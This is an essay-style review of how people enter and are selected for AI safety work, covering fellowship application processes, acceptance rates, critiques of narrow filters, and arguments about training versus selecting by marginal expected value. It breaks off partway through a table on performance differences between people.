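# Selecting people for AI safety work: narrow filters, marginal value and training programmes

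## How people enter AI safety work and how they are chosen

AI safety is research, policy and support work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims their builders intend, is one part of it. People disagree about what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that including every project that aims to reduce harm from AI systems fits badly with how the field's own researchers and organisations talk. The groups that train and hire people for this work are mostly concerned with catastrophic risks.

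A few dozen people worked full time on risks from advanced AI in 2017, and more than a thousand did by 2025, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Many more people want to join AI safety organisations than the organisations take on. People in the field now argue about how the organisations choose and whom they lose as a result.

### The work and who pays for it

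More than 80% of technical researchers run experiments on language models, according to *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a 2026 guide for applicants; the rest do theory, which is close to pure mathematics. Policy staff research law and regulation, lobby, advise governments or write internal rules at AI companies. Operations staff handle contracts, money and recruitment. Field-builders bring people into the field, train them and connect them to jobs and funding. Grantmakers decide which projects get money. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek, 2026), a review of writing on hiring in the field, cites an estimate of 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide, who together distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

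Żurek thinks that Coefficient Giving, a foundation known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, probably supplies well over half of all philanthropic funding for AI safety. Its capacity-building (roughly, field-building) team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* by Bergal (2026), a member of the team. The recipients include 80,000 Hours and several of the training programmes described below. Governments now provide a good deal of money as well. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a 2026 history built on a table of 323 dated events, puts government funding ahead of philanthropy from around 2023, based on the grants that could be itemised. AI companies pay for their own safety teams, and some run fellowships.

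### The usual route

A technical newcomer typically goes from a student group or introductory course to a bootcamp, then to a mentored fellowship, and then to a job or research grant. "Training programme" covers the courses, bootcamps and fellowships. People often skip steps. The *Roadmap* guide estimates the move takes several months if things go well and a year or more for the median person.

The first step into AI safety work takes little time. In 2025 OAISI, a student group at Oxford, offered a six-week introductory course that took two hours a week, in groups of five to eight with a facilitator. The people choosing applicants at this stage are often students, and may have only an application form to judge from. On one university group's *AI Safety Fellowship Application*, applicants give their degree programme and mark the technical subjects they know, such as data structures, statistics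 and linear algebra. BlueDot Impact runs short courses with a staff of seven. Its courses are easy to get into and, according to 80,000 Hours, have reached more than 7,000 people.

A filter is any step that removes people from consideration, including their own decision not to apply. Filters can start as early as the application for an introductory course. *On revolutionary love in AI safety* describes a student who spent over two hours applying for a campus club's introductory course, lost all interest when the club rejected him, and turned to ordinary machine-learning engineering. This is one friend's story, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

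The next step is technical training. The standard bootcamp is ARENA, a month of hands-on programming covering deep learning, the transformer architecture behind current language models, and methods for working out what happens inside a network. Organisers choose who attends in person, but the material is online, so anyone can work through it alone or in a study group. Many fellowship mentors assume that applicants know this material.

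Serious selection begins with fellowships. A fellowship is a fixed-term, usually paid programme in which a newcomer does a project under a mentor, though student groups also call their reading courses fellowships. Part-time, unpaid online programmes such as SPAR take people who are working or studying. Full-time fellowships are similar to research jobs. MATS, probably the best known, offered its autumn 2026 fellows ten weeks of mentorship, housing, meals, $5,000 a month, and a further $8,000 a month for computing.

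One applicant kept a log of the process. yeedrag (2025), in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, describes seven applications, five of which appear here:

| Programme | What the applicant did | Hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR | Form, essays on chosen projects, two short interviews with mentors | 9 | Offer |
| MATS | Form, references, essays for chosen mentors, coding test, work test | 22 | No offer |
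| Astra | Form, references, coding test, work tests, five-hour research exercise, interview | 17.5 | Offer, accepted |
| ERA | Form, recorded video answers, references, one-hour live interview | 3.5 | Offer |
| LASR Labs | Form, test of machine-learning fundamentals | 4 | Withdrew before the final interview |

In a work test, applicants do a sample of the job. For MATS, yeedrag wrote a research proposal. The five-hour test for Astra, a fellowship at the Constellation research centre in Berkeley, involved forming hypotheses on a set topic, running experiments and preparing a presentation on them.

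Programmes differ more in who chooses applicants than in the steps they use. At SPAR, each mentor reads the essays about their own project and interviews the promising applicants. LASR admits people and puts them into teams before pairing them with a project. MATS long left reviewing to each "stream" (a mentor or small group of mentors) and first centralised it in summer 2026, according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* Programmes can also make mistakes. SPAR first told one applicant, yeedrag, that no project had accepted them, and the offer came only after two surprised mentors got in touch.

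Applicants can't easily tell which evidence counts. yeedrag got full marks on the MATS coding test but no offer. *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, written by someone who applied for autumn 2026, reports a score of 435 out of 600 on a different test, apparently near the bottom of the range, and a place with OpenAI's safety team. This second applicant had no machine-learning experience on their CV, answered 14 essay questions for nine streams, was rejected by eight of them, and thought that one essay had won the only interview. The 25-minute interview opened with a presentation on a paper the applicant had received the day before. The whole application process took 35 to 40 hours.

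Two successful applicants and their guesses are too little evidence to show how useful the tests are. Better evidence would be the tests' predictive validity, the correlation between selection scores and later performance. Programmes have trouble measuring this because they see the later performance only of people they admitted, and the correlation within that group can differ greatly from the correlation among all applicants. Statisticians call this distortion range restriction.

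The policy route is broadly similar. GovAI, a research organisation, runs three-month fellowships for early-career people and for professionals new to AI governance, each built around a supervised project. Government posts can have further requirements, such as citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree. Operations staff and other generalists have almost no such route. Żurek notes that fellowships select strongly for research skills, and thinks a generalist's best way in is still personal connections.

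Employers make the final decision, usually on much more evidence. The interview study *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports 670 applications for a single special-projects post, and reading times of 30 seconds to about five minutes per candidate. One senior professional went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with the leadership, and a work trial, in which the candidate does the job for a short period. Trials do reveal things that CVs don't. At one organisation, people with impressive operations careers did surprisingly poorly in them, and a candidate with a less obvious background did very well. Employers are cautious partly because experienced people have limited capacity to supervise newcomers. MATS found that this lack of mentor capacity was driving "hyper-selective hiring".

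Some people get a grant and work independently. At the ARM Fund, which funds work on AI risk, one investigator writes an assessment and scores the application from −5 to +5, and other fund managers then add their own scores. According to ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process*, an application probably needs an average score between 2.5 and 3 to be approved.

### From personal contacts to organised programmes

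Most of this talent pipeline is recent. Acelas (2025) gives an admittedly simplified history in *How did the AI Safety talent pipeline come to work so well?* In this account, the conceptual groundwork was laid before 2016, a small community then spent about five years building skills and organisations, and from 2022 there was a push to turn public interest in AI into people doing the work.

The life stories Bergal collected suggest how people entered the field around the turning point. Max Nadeau, now a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, received what he calls an "extremely random" invitation to a small workshop in 2022. Someone there offered him a teaching post at a bootcamp, with three weeks to learn the material. That led to an internship at Redwood Research, a safety organisation, where he got to know the person who later offered him a job. When Bergal's team asked 329 people in 2023 to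 name the main influences on their careers, a quarter named a university group and only 2% named MATS. The team found its respondents partly through field-building organisations, so the exact shares are unreliable, but such a wide gap probably reflects a real difference in influence.

MATS started as a part-time project run by Stanford students. By 2026 it was placing about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort and moving to three cohorts a year. By then AI companies were running similar programmes. Anthropic said it had its own fellowship because the problems ahead needed a broader pool of researchers.

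### The numbers in 2026

Żurek reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows should finish such programmes in 2026. The acceptance figure comes from her own research, which was unpublished when she wrote, and she gives no source for the number of fellows. 80,000 Hours cites a similar estimate by Constellation and Kairos, which runs SPAR, of about 2,000 research fellows and 300 others. The two estimates may not be independent, because Żurek was a fellow at Constellation in the first half of 2026.

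Acceptance rates differ widely between programmes. Anthropic's fellowship took 32 people from more than 2,000 applications in autumn 2025, a rate of at most 1.6%. The *Roadmap* guide gives rates of about 5% for MATS in summer 2026 and about 20% for SPAR in autumn 2025. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* lists 14 fellows from 240 applications, or just under 6%.

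Rates this low are compatible with thousands of graduates because they are calculated per application, and one person sends many. Someone with a 3% chance at each of seven programmes would have a 19% chance of at least one offer (1 − 0.97⁷) if the decisions were independent. They aren't, because every application reflects the same person's strengths and weaknesses. yeedrag got three offers from seven applications, and many others presumably got none. The total number of fellows may also count some people twice, since a person can finish two programmes in a year.

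### Three complaints that run together

People who object to "gatekeeping" in AI safety may have any of three things in mind.

A programme has a high bar if it admits only people it expects to do very good work. A low acceptance rate is poor evidence of a high bar, because a large number of hopeless applications will lower the rate whatever the standard is. Żurek reports that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for, which is better evidence.

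A narrow criterion restricts what counts as evidence that a candidate is good. Taking only mathematics contest medallists, or only graduates of a few elite universities, would be narrow even if the bar were low. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, five people on the hiring side described screening questions about values that in practice measured familiarity with the community: which events and programmes candidates had attended, and whether they knew the vocabulary. A former civil servant with twenty years of relevant experience could be excellent at the job and still fail that screen.

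Discouraging messages can put off people who have never been assessed, or discourage applicants more than their assessment warrants. The MATS fellow who wrote *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* complains that many fellowships have an "aura of being impossible to get into". The fellow argues that a programme loses out when someone stays away because they believe the odds are 10,000 to 1 when they are really 1,000 to 1. Rejection letters can also mislead. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* points out that many organisations send everyone the same letter, so rejected applicants cannot tell whether they came close or had no chance.

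A programme can set a high bar without using narrow criteria or discouraging applicants. One autumn 2026 MATS applicant cleared a high bar without machine-learning experience or a degree from a top university, and now urges others to apply even if they feel unqualified. A programme could also widen its criteria or rewrite its letters without admitting more people.

Lowering the bar is a different proposal, and its merit depends on what an extra place is worth. A false negative is a rejected applicant whose work would have been good enough to justify a place. Whether someone who narrowly missed selection was a false negative depends on marginal expected value, which is the average benefit expected from one more person or place, minus what the same money and mentoring would have produced elsewhere. If results are heavy-tailed, with a few people accounting for a large share of the total, the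 amount subtracted can be large. The value of a place also depends on the programme's counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what a graduate went on to do and what they would have done without the programme.

Critics of the current filters argue that they reject capable people and discourage others from trying, and that the field should train many more people. Defenders of selectivity argue that mentors' time and donors' money are scarce, so each place should go where it adds the most expected value.

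## The case against narrow filters and for training more people

Critics of the current filters usually argue one part of their case at a time. Put together, it runs:

1. People can become much better at AI safety work than they are when they first apply.
2. Early judgements of how good someone will become are unreliable.
3. People act on those judgements: they give up after a rejection, or never apply.
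4. Filters therefore lose some people who would have become good.
5. Training recovers some of these people at a cost the field can afford.

Even a selector that does far better than chance could reject many good people if enough people apply, so the argument doesn't depend on filters being useless. Someone can also agree that filters reject good people but doubt that training those people is worth the money and attention.

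### How much people improve

In November 2022, a student who was dropping out of Stanford to work on alignment posted *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken* on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers. The student was reacting to *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time*, an essay by Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez. They argued that roughly half of alignment researchers should stop trying to solve alignment directly and instead "buy time", for example by persuading AI companies to slow down. They thought the choice of who should switch depended on talent, and claimed that after someone has spent 6 to 12 months on alignment, it is often easy to tell whether they have a reasonable chance of becoming one of the very best.

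To the student, this amounted to giving each person a percentile and telling everyone below some cut-off to do something else. The objection is that "people can improve at things". After a year, a person almost certainly hasn't tried every way of getting better, so nobody should be confident in a forecast made then. The student also guessed that constant hints that people aren't good enough, and never could be, cause a lot of burnout. The post has no data on this, and the student didn't know whether burnout was more common in AI safety than elsewhere. Other productive communities also sort people this way. Medicine, for example, filters hard at every stage. But AI safety may be unusually open about it. One commenter had heard "you might not be smart enough" more openly there than in any other community, including very selective ones.

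Larsen and colleagues had made a weaker claim than the one the student heard. They were asking people to change jobs within AI safety, and they admitted that alignment researchers get poor feedback on their work. They thought it relatively easy to identify the top 10–20% of junior researchers, but extremely hard to predict who within the top 10% will turn out exceptional. They gave no evidence for either figure. But if something similar holds for applicants, a fellowship that accepts 3% is choosing partly at random.

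The student offered little evidence of how much people improve in practice, and conceded this in the comments. Lawrence Chan (2023) gives more in *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*. Chan, then a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), knew many people who had started with little mathematics or computer science and were doing novel research within a few years, mostly through self-study.

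Newcomers don't all improve at the same speed. A commenter on the student's post suggested that each person has a "talent coefficient" for each skill, which determines how much they gain from an hour of practice. The commenter's own coefficients were about 1 for drawing and 0.1 for basketball, so the commenter gained as much from one hour of drawing practice as from ten hours of basketball. If that is right, selectors should care less about how good newcomers are now than about how fast they are learning, which an application form hardly shows.

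The same commenter reported the view of John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who has trained others, that people have about five years' worth of bad ideas to get through before they produce good ones. This claim is second-hand, and it supports both sides. If good work takes five years to appear, a judgement after one year is unreliable, but someone who is going to fail may also not find out for years. Several people in the discussion preferred a smaller experiment, which was to work on alignment for a month or as a serious hobby.

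### Why early judgements go wrong

Chan wrote the post in about four hours, and most of it is an explanation of how each kind of evidence misleads.

Applications contain little information, and even a long work test shows only a few hours of work. Reviewers in the first round of Berkeley's AI doctoral programme were expected to spend about ten minutes on each application. Written applications don't show motivation, project management or a sense for which questions are worth pursuing, and almost every newcomer's research ideas are bad at first. Luck also affects interviews. An applicant may have solved a nearly identical coding problem the week before, or may, like Chan, think badly at eight in the morning. Some applicants are rejected for reasons unrelated to them, because the money has run out or someone has made a clerical error. Chan had heard of a very qualified candidate who was rejected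 because of such an error and later got the same job.

Recruiters can find out how much written applications leave out by talking to the people they ruled out on paper. JJ Hepburn of AI Safety Support, a group that advised newcomers, did this after advertising a role, and some of the rankings changed. One applicant had written that they belonged to a group they had in fact founded. Another had left things out because they assumed Hepburn would look them up online. Hepburn describes this in *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline*, a set of conversations from when GPT-3 was OpenAI's best-known model.

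Chan thinks first impressions at conferences and parties are even worse evidence, because they are formed in a few minutes and mix ability with charm, appearance and reputation. A senior researcher who tells a newcomer that they probably won't be a great researcher may only be stating the base rate, since most people won't. Performance in a job is better evidence, but people can do badly for reasons that won't apply in their next job, such as a poor fit with a manager or a bad year. Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, told Bergal about three early internships, one of them "kind of useless" for impact and another "a bit of a mess". He then joined Anthropic, found a very good mentor and discovered he was suited to interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks.

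The closest thing to a measurement in Chan's post is an exercise by an anonymous senior researcher, who listed 60 junior people, all already motivated by AI safety, whom they had met before 2021. The researcher estimated how promising each had seemed at the time, on a ten-point scale, then scored each again in light of what had happened since. The average score changed by only 0.05 points, so the first impressions were neither too kind nor too harsh overall. But the changes for individuals had a standard deviation of 1.37 points, which is large when most of the scores lay between 5 and 8. The two people with the highest current scores had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". The researcher reconstructed the early scores from memory, already knowing how things had turned out, which probably made the first impressions look more accurate than they were. On the other hand,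 some of the differences must reflect people who really did change, which a selector could hardly have predicted.

Chan also offers his own history. He avoided science and mathematics where he could at school and couldn't program when he started university. In 2015 the organiser of a workshop run by the Center for Applied Rationality told him he was probably not good enough at mathematics to contribute to AI safety, a mistake the organiser admitted in 2017. Chan had by then been studying mathematics and computer science for about two hours a day for almost seven months, he recalled in a comment on *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken*. Other senior people encouraged him to carry on. OpenAI rejected him for internships in 2017 and 2018 without an interview, and he later took leave from his doctorate after a long depression. By early 2023 he had worked at Redwood Research as well as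 ARC, and in a single year had contributed to at least five papers he was proud of.

Beth Barnes, who ran the ARC evaluations project that later became the independent evaluator METR, sent Chan a longer list. She barely passed undergraduate computer science. She spent most of a research internship stuck on what she thought was a deep problem with an algorithm but was actually a bug she had introduced. She concluded that technical research wasn't for her. No large technology company ever interviewed her for an internship. One AI lab declined to extend her contract and offered her a very junior operations job, and managers at a lab discussed firing her. She nearly had a panic attack over the coding test for Redwood's machine-learning bootcamp and thinks she probably fell below its usual threshold. When she worked in pairs at the bootcamp, she found that she wasn't much slower than people with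 excellent reputations as programmers.

Barnes has also been a hiring manager, and her doubts in that role are perhaps better evidence than her setbacks. She felt very uncertain in most cases, even after extended work trials. She wanted to know how fast a candidate would grow, but she could see only their present skill, along with the effects of how much attention she had given them and whether they had worked from the office. Several people she turned away had better technical skills than she remembered having at their age.

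These histories are limited evidence because they come from people who succeeded. Twenty such stories could come from 40 rejected applicants or from 4,000, and the critics' case is far stronger if the number is 40. The filters also didn't lose Chan or Barnes, who both kept going. The people a filter does lose end up in other careers, so the appendix doesn't include them. The histories do show that someone can have a good career after a string of bad early signs.

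### What people do with a rejection

A noisy verdict does little harm to someone who applies again, but Chan worries that people give up instead. He had spoken to a few who gave up on AI safety after MATS or REMIX, a Redwood bootcamp, rejected them. He had met many more who were too scared to apply for any technical research post after one bad conversation with a top researcher. Others ruled themselves out before anyone had judged them, and Chan was often surprised by how many people didn't apply for jobs they were clearly qualified for, at organisations that would have liked to hire them. He thinks this is partly because the things people are good at feel easy to them, and because they know all their own failures but hear mainly about other people's successes.

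The judges are often much less sure of these verdicts than the newcomers are. In a comment under Chan's post, one senior person said they basically never form a confident negative view of someone's competence from a single meeting, and expect people to change a good deal within a year or two. A mentor of newcomers who live far from Berkeley and London said that such newcomers may know the field only through text and an occasional call, so one discouraging message can be a large part of all the feedback they ever get.

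However, a former researcher commented under the student's post that they had indeed been below the cut-off and wished they had given up on AI safety earlier. They thought it would probably have been better for them if the field's guides had told people below that level not to try. They were now happy in a relaxed, well-paid job in practical machine learning, and feared that pushing too many people into AI safety would make more people suffer as they had. They also wanted career guides to be written for the reader's good, as guides to ordinary jobs are, rather than for the good of the whole project.

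This is the best argument that encouraging people can harm them. A programme that takes more chances on people will produce more people who spend a year or two failing, and most of the harm falls on them. One person replied that it is still better for more people to try and fail than for the field to tell them not to try, though this is easier to believe for someone who isn't at risk of failing. But the former researcher wasn't sure they would have believed a warning, and they found out whether they were good enough by trying. A personal warning is only as good as the assessment behind it. A guide that honestly described the odds, the pay and the usual length of the search wouldn't require assessing anyone, and it would have given the former researcher much of what they wanted.

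Being rejected from one programme also makes it harder to get into the next. Hepburn described some people as capable, "but unassessably so". They may have read and thought about alignment for years, but have no way to show it on a form. If they miss the first programme, they have nothing prestigious to show the second. Hepburn gave the example of an applicant who comes 53rd when there are 50 places. This person is almost indistinguishable from the one who came 50th, but a year later their CVs may look very different. Hepburn had seen people get only one chance, and knew applicants to a major fund who had received no feedback and wouldn't apply again.

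Selectors have little reason to correct this. They must be able to justify their hires, and Hepburn thought this makes them lean towards avoiding bad hires, even if they miss good ones. An organisation can see a bad hire for months but sees no sign that it missed a good one.

*A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* describes the difficulty in terms of skill. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organisations, wanted to hire only the most competent people it could get. That is reasonable for a single employer, but people need somewhere to become good enough for MIRI to hire. If every organisation hires only people who are already skilled, nobody trains the others. Bootcamps and fellowships have since filled part of this gap, but fellowships are now so selective that people need somewhere to become good enough to get into them.

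### Genius and other narrow standards

In the pipeline interviews, Toon, who had run a training project called RAISE, complained about one thing newcomers hear, the "myth that you need to be super smart". Toon had the impression that funders were looking for the next Einstein. Toon felt well placed to attempt alignment research but was unwilling to risk spending six months on it and getting nowhere. Toon thought people in this position need direction, encouragement and a way to pay their bills.

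Opponents of the genius standard object that it has no agreed meaning. A judge who looks for brilliance in a conversation will tend to find it in people who are confident, talk in a familiar way and went to a prestigious university. The standard also leaves out much of what research requires, such as persistence, honest reporting and dropping an idea when the evidence goes against it. Large projects need engineers who can build the experiments as well as people who think of them. Examples of valuable safety research by people of fairly ordinary ability would strengthen the objection, but few researchers would want to be named as examples. The objection also doesn't answer the harder point that, if nobody knows how to teach the most important skills, selectors may only be able to look for people who already have them, especially if a few exceptional people produce most of the value.

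A second kind of narrowness is that nearly every route into the field is designed for researchers. According to *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, an April 2026 post from Kairos and Constellation, the field is short of programme managers, chiefs of staff, founders and other generalists. Ambitious junior people could learn these jobs, but they choose research fellowships because employers recognise them, and then become full-time researchers even when the work suits them badly. Kairos and Constellation know the applicants well, but they also had an interest in making this argument because they were announcing a residency for generalists.

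Screening on research skill can exclude many good organisers. Suppose 100 people apply for five research places, and research skill is unrelated to skill at running an organisation. The best organiser among them would have a 95% chance of being rejected. The two skills are probably somewhat correlated, which would lower that figure. But rejected applicants who know of no other way into AI safety may reasonably conclude that they aren't needed, and organisers who never wanted to do research may not apply at all.

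Employers may reply that a technical person can usually learn to manage, while a manager without a technical background will struggle to learn enough of the science to set good priorities. That is plausible for the head of a research team, but it is a weaker reason to prefer former research fellows for recruiting, running events or dealing with politicians.

Selectors narrow the field further when they favour people they already know. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, had been vetting applicants to a new team. In *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published by the AI publication Transformer, he says it is "just so much easier" to take someone he already knows, because an unknown applicant has to be vetted from scratch. His reason is practical, since a known person takes a busy selector less effort to assess and is perhaps a safer choice. But a field that saves effort in this way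 will keep hiring from the same few cities and friendship groups, and applicants from outside them will be at a disadvantage because nobody knows them.

### What training adds

The argument so far shows at most that filters lose good people. The case for training more of them also requires that training makes people useful and that it benefits the field more than the same effort would elsewhere.

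One anonymous contributor to the interviews thought it was obvious that anyone who could understand the concepts and was willing to try hard should get funding, until the field had something like 10,000 people and the bar had to rise. The field then had perhaps 200 researchers, which the contributor saw as far too few, and dropping the worst 5% would remove only about ten people. At $60,000 a year, $10 billion would pay for more than 166,000 years of work. That calculation covers only salaries and leaves out, above all, the time of the people who would have to supervise the newcomers. The interviewer rightly warned that proposals to expand the field will be popular whether or not they are right, because so many people are trying to get in.

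One mentor can supervise several people at once. Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, described a scheme that began with 14 people from an introductory course. He gave each of them half an hour a week while they read and wrote about existing research, then kept seven of them and gave each an hour a week while they attempted an open problem. Each stage took about seven hours of his week, and a student-founded initiative at Stanford handled the interviews and logistics. He wanted other researchers to copy the model. Seven hours a week is a lot of time for a senior researcher, but it is well spent if even two or three of the 14 go on to do years of good work.

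Employers' difficulty in hiring suggests that training more people could help. According to 80,000 Hours, some AI safety jobs attract hundreds of applicants, but only a small fraction have what the employer wants, and they tend to get several offers. The best candidate is often much stronger than the second best, and some posts stay empty. A training programme would be very valuable if it turned applicants who fall just short into strong candidates, but if it only produced more applicants at that level, it would mostly increase the number of people turned down.

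The general argument for recruiting and training people is called the multiplier effect. Bergal gives a simple version in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. A person can spend a little time doing direct work, such as research or policy, or persuading an equally talented friend to do it for the rest of their career. The second choice nearly doubles the person's lifetime impact. Bergal says this depends on how good the person's own direct work would have been and how easily they can persuade people of similar talent.

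The value of bringing in someone new depends heavily on the details. Suppose a researcher has ten useful years left, produces one unit of value in each, and gives up one year to bring someone else in. The researcher loses one unit, and the newcomer has nine years left to work.

| What the year achieves if it succeeds | Gain in units | Chance of success needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| An equally able person joins who would otherwise have done nothing useful | 9 | 11% |
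| The newcomer is half as productive | 4.5 | 22% |
| The newcomer would have joined two years later anyway | 2 | 50% |
| The newcomer takes a job from someone 90% as productive, who then leaves the field | 0.9 | Cannot break even |

In the first row, the researcher breaks even if one recruiting attempt in nine succeeds. In the last row, recruiting loses value even if every attempt succeeds. The multiplier is large only if the number of posts grows with the number of people, or if the new people are much better than those they displace.

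Bergal's evidence is mostly about persuasion. Her team's surveys and interviews suggest that deliberate efforts often change what people do with their careers. She adds that programmes and events can have a sizeable effect without being exceptionally good, whereas most writing and video reaches few people. If so, the field can add programmes without first finding a brilliant team to run each one. She admits that she has no rigorous way to compare the value of field-building with that of direct work. But she thinks many of the people the larger safety organisations only just decide to hire could found a field-building organisation or be one of its first employees, and would do more good there.

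As a funder of such projects, Bergal has seen more of them than almost anyone, but she also has a stake in the conclusion. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, was more cautious when she put the claim to him. He didn't know how many of these people could do it, but thought those who could should strongly consider it. Redwood and MATS had taken different approaches to getting more safety research done, and he found it very unclear which was better. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, agreed that people undervalue field-building, but wanted working researchers to spend a larger share of their time on it.

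Readers of Bergal's post raised other objections. One had met dozens of people with experience in areas like public health or homelessness who felt pressure to move into AI regardless of their skills and interests. In the table's terms, their previous work had value, which should be subtracted from the gain. Another reader expected AI to overtake the trainees, and guessed that perhaps half of those starting serious work on AI safety in the next year would always lag behind AI systems in research ability. This reader would already give less priority to the earliest stages of recruitment. One reply was that many people do useful work within a year of getting involved, so the objection is strongest for work with high-school students. The reader also accepted that the objection applies much less to policy and communication than to research.

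The most serious worry was that training programmes supply people to the companies racing to build more powerful AI. One reader responded with an invented example in which 10,000 people work on making AI more capable and 1,000 on making it safe. If a programme adds 500 to each side, the ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1. That looks like progress if safety depends on the ratio, but if it depends on how soon very powerful systems arrive, the programme has made things worse by adding 500 people who work on making AI more capable. Another reader suggested that early efforts to interest people in AI risk had, loosely speaking, led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that if field-building is held responsible for these companies, it has probably done more harm than good to date. Someone replied that anyone who blames field-building for the companies should also credit it with the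 whole movement to prevent catastrophe, and that with so much money now going into AI, a few more recruits can hardly speed it up.

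## The case for choosing people by marginal expected value

Defenders of selectivity can grant that filters lose some capable people. Their rule is that a programme should admit a person when that person's expected contribution exceeds what the same mentor hours and money would produce in their best alternative use.

"Expected" value is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone with a 10% chance of producing 100 units of useful research and a 90% chance of producing none has the same expected value as someone certain to produce 10. Only counterfactual impact counts, so accepting a brilliant applicant may add little if another good programme would take them anyway.

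### What an hour of mentoring costs

A mentor who spends an hour with one person gives up whatever they would have achieved with the best alternative, such as supervising someone else or doing research. Economists call this an opportunity cost, and it is high when good mentors are scarce.

Suppose a mentor has ten hours a week to divide between supervision and research, and each weekly hour of research yields one unit over the programme. Six people apply.

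| Candidate | Expected output (units) | Mentor hours needed per week | Units per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| E | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| F | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |

The mentor does best by taking A, B and C, who fill the ten hours and should produce 41 units. D should produce more than C but needs twice the supervision, and the best group that includes D (B, D and E) should produce only 27. D is still a good candidate, because six hours spent on D would yield twice as much as six hours of the mentor's own research.

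If a second mentor brings the total to 18 hours, the mentors should take everyone except F, for 56 units. Rejecting D was correct with ten hours but would be a false negative with 18, though nothing about D has changed. They should reject F however many hours they have, unless they run out of research worth doing. If the first mentor had only five hours, B and C together (21 units) would beat A (20), so the mentor should reject A, the applicant with the highest expected output.

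Money is a separate limit. If the stipend and computing budget for one place would produce four units elsewhere, E is never worth admitting, even when mentors have spare time.

### Looking for outliers

One reply to *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken* defended filtering by comparing alignment with medicine. Poor organic chemistry results, grades or entrance exam scores can keep someone out of an American medical school, and a graduate who can't get a hospital training post can't practise. Armies spend decades filtering candidates for general, and companies and universities do much the same. The commenter thought all these systems were broken, but blamed poor filters rather than filtering itself. The commenter added that bad alignment work can do damage and that most alignment work was then happening outside institutions with well-defined filters, so people should to some extent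 filter themselves.

Medical exams are a good precedent for a minimum standard because they largely serve to protect patients from doctors who would harm them. A fellowship that takes 3% of its applicants is trying to find the best people, so its selectivity needs a different justification.

Another reply argued that if nobody can teach a skill, selectors have to look for people who already have it, and that how hard they should look depends on how much better the best people are. An army should search for exceptional generals if each is worth 1,000 good ones, but it has much less reason to if each is worth three.

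The reply cited Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, as an example of someone whose skill is hard to teach, since his long series of essays on reasoning had not produced a second Yudkowsky. Someone asked how anybody would recognise a second one, and the suggestions were writing ability and acknowledgement by the first. Another participant joked that armies big enough to need several ranks of general all select for loyalty rather than brilliance. Selectors who can't measure the ability they want may similarly settle for a trait they find reassuring.

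The evidence that research skill is hard to teach is thin. One commenter had heard second-hand that a group of newcomers once worked intensively under a leading researcher and produced no novel results, but Chan knew people who went from little mathematics to original research within a few years. Both accounts could be right if technical skills can be taught but a sense for which problems matter mostly can't. Even if an ability is hard to teach, that is a reason to select for it only if selectors can recognise it.

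### The elitism debate in effective altruism

The same argument had already divided effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and brought many people into AI safety. *EA is elitist. Should it stay that way?*, a forum post from around January 2016, noted that the movement favours the few charities that do far more good than the rest, and argued that if people differ as much as charities do, recruiters should concentrate on the most effective people. Bill Gates then had about $79 billion and the median American about $44,900, so recruiting Gates could bring in as much money as recruiting over a million ordinary Americans. The post also used the medical comparison, arguing that surgical patients want medical schools to have put competence ahead of being welcoming.

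Readers raised several objections. Powerful people are hard to reach, so an hour spent on ordinary people might achieve more. An elitist reputation could put off politicians, who must avoid seeming to despise voters. A movement of privileged people would miss skills and perspectives that are more common elsewhere. One reader noted that the top 1% of Americans received a little over 10% of after-tax income, so everyone else together had far more to give.

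A defender replied that members of Giving What We Can, who pledge part of their income to charity, had promised about $0.6 billion, while one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, had pledged more than $3 billion. The movement had spent little time recruiting such people compared with the time it spent on public outreach. Others responded that public outreach may have made the private recruiting possible.

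Most of this disagreement was about the numbers, because recruiters apply the same marginal-value rule whether they conclude that billionaires take too many resources to reach or that they are worth it. Another participant observed that political campaigns need large numbers of people because everyone has one vote, while other problems may not. By the same reasoning, an organisation that wants to change AI law through public pressure may need many more people than a research group.

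Money is also unusually easy to assess. Anyone can look up roughly how rich Bill Gates is before trying to recruit him, but a selector can't look up how much good research a 22-year-old will do. The post discusses talent much less than money.

### How far people differ in hindsight

In *How much does performance differ between people?*, Max Daniel of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours informally reviewed research on scientists, entrepreneurs, artists and ordinary workers. Their review is the fullest attempt to quantify differences in talent. They found enormous differences in some fields. Among companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator, for example, the top 1% account for more than four-fifths of the total value. They found smaller differences in other fields. The table gives the output of people at three points in the ranking as multiples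 of the median person's output.

| Group and measure | Top 10% threshold | Top 1% threshold | Top 0.01% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelists with at least six weeks on the *New York Times* bestseller list, by weeks on it | 3.8 | 26 | 1,200 |
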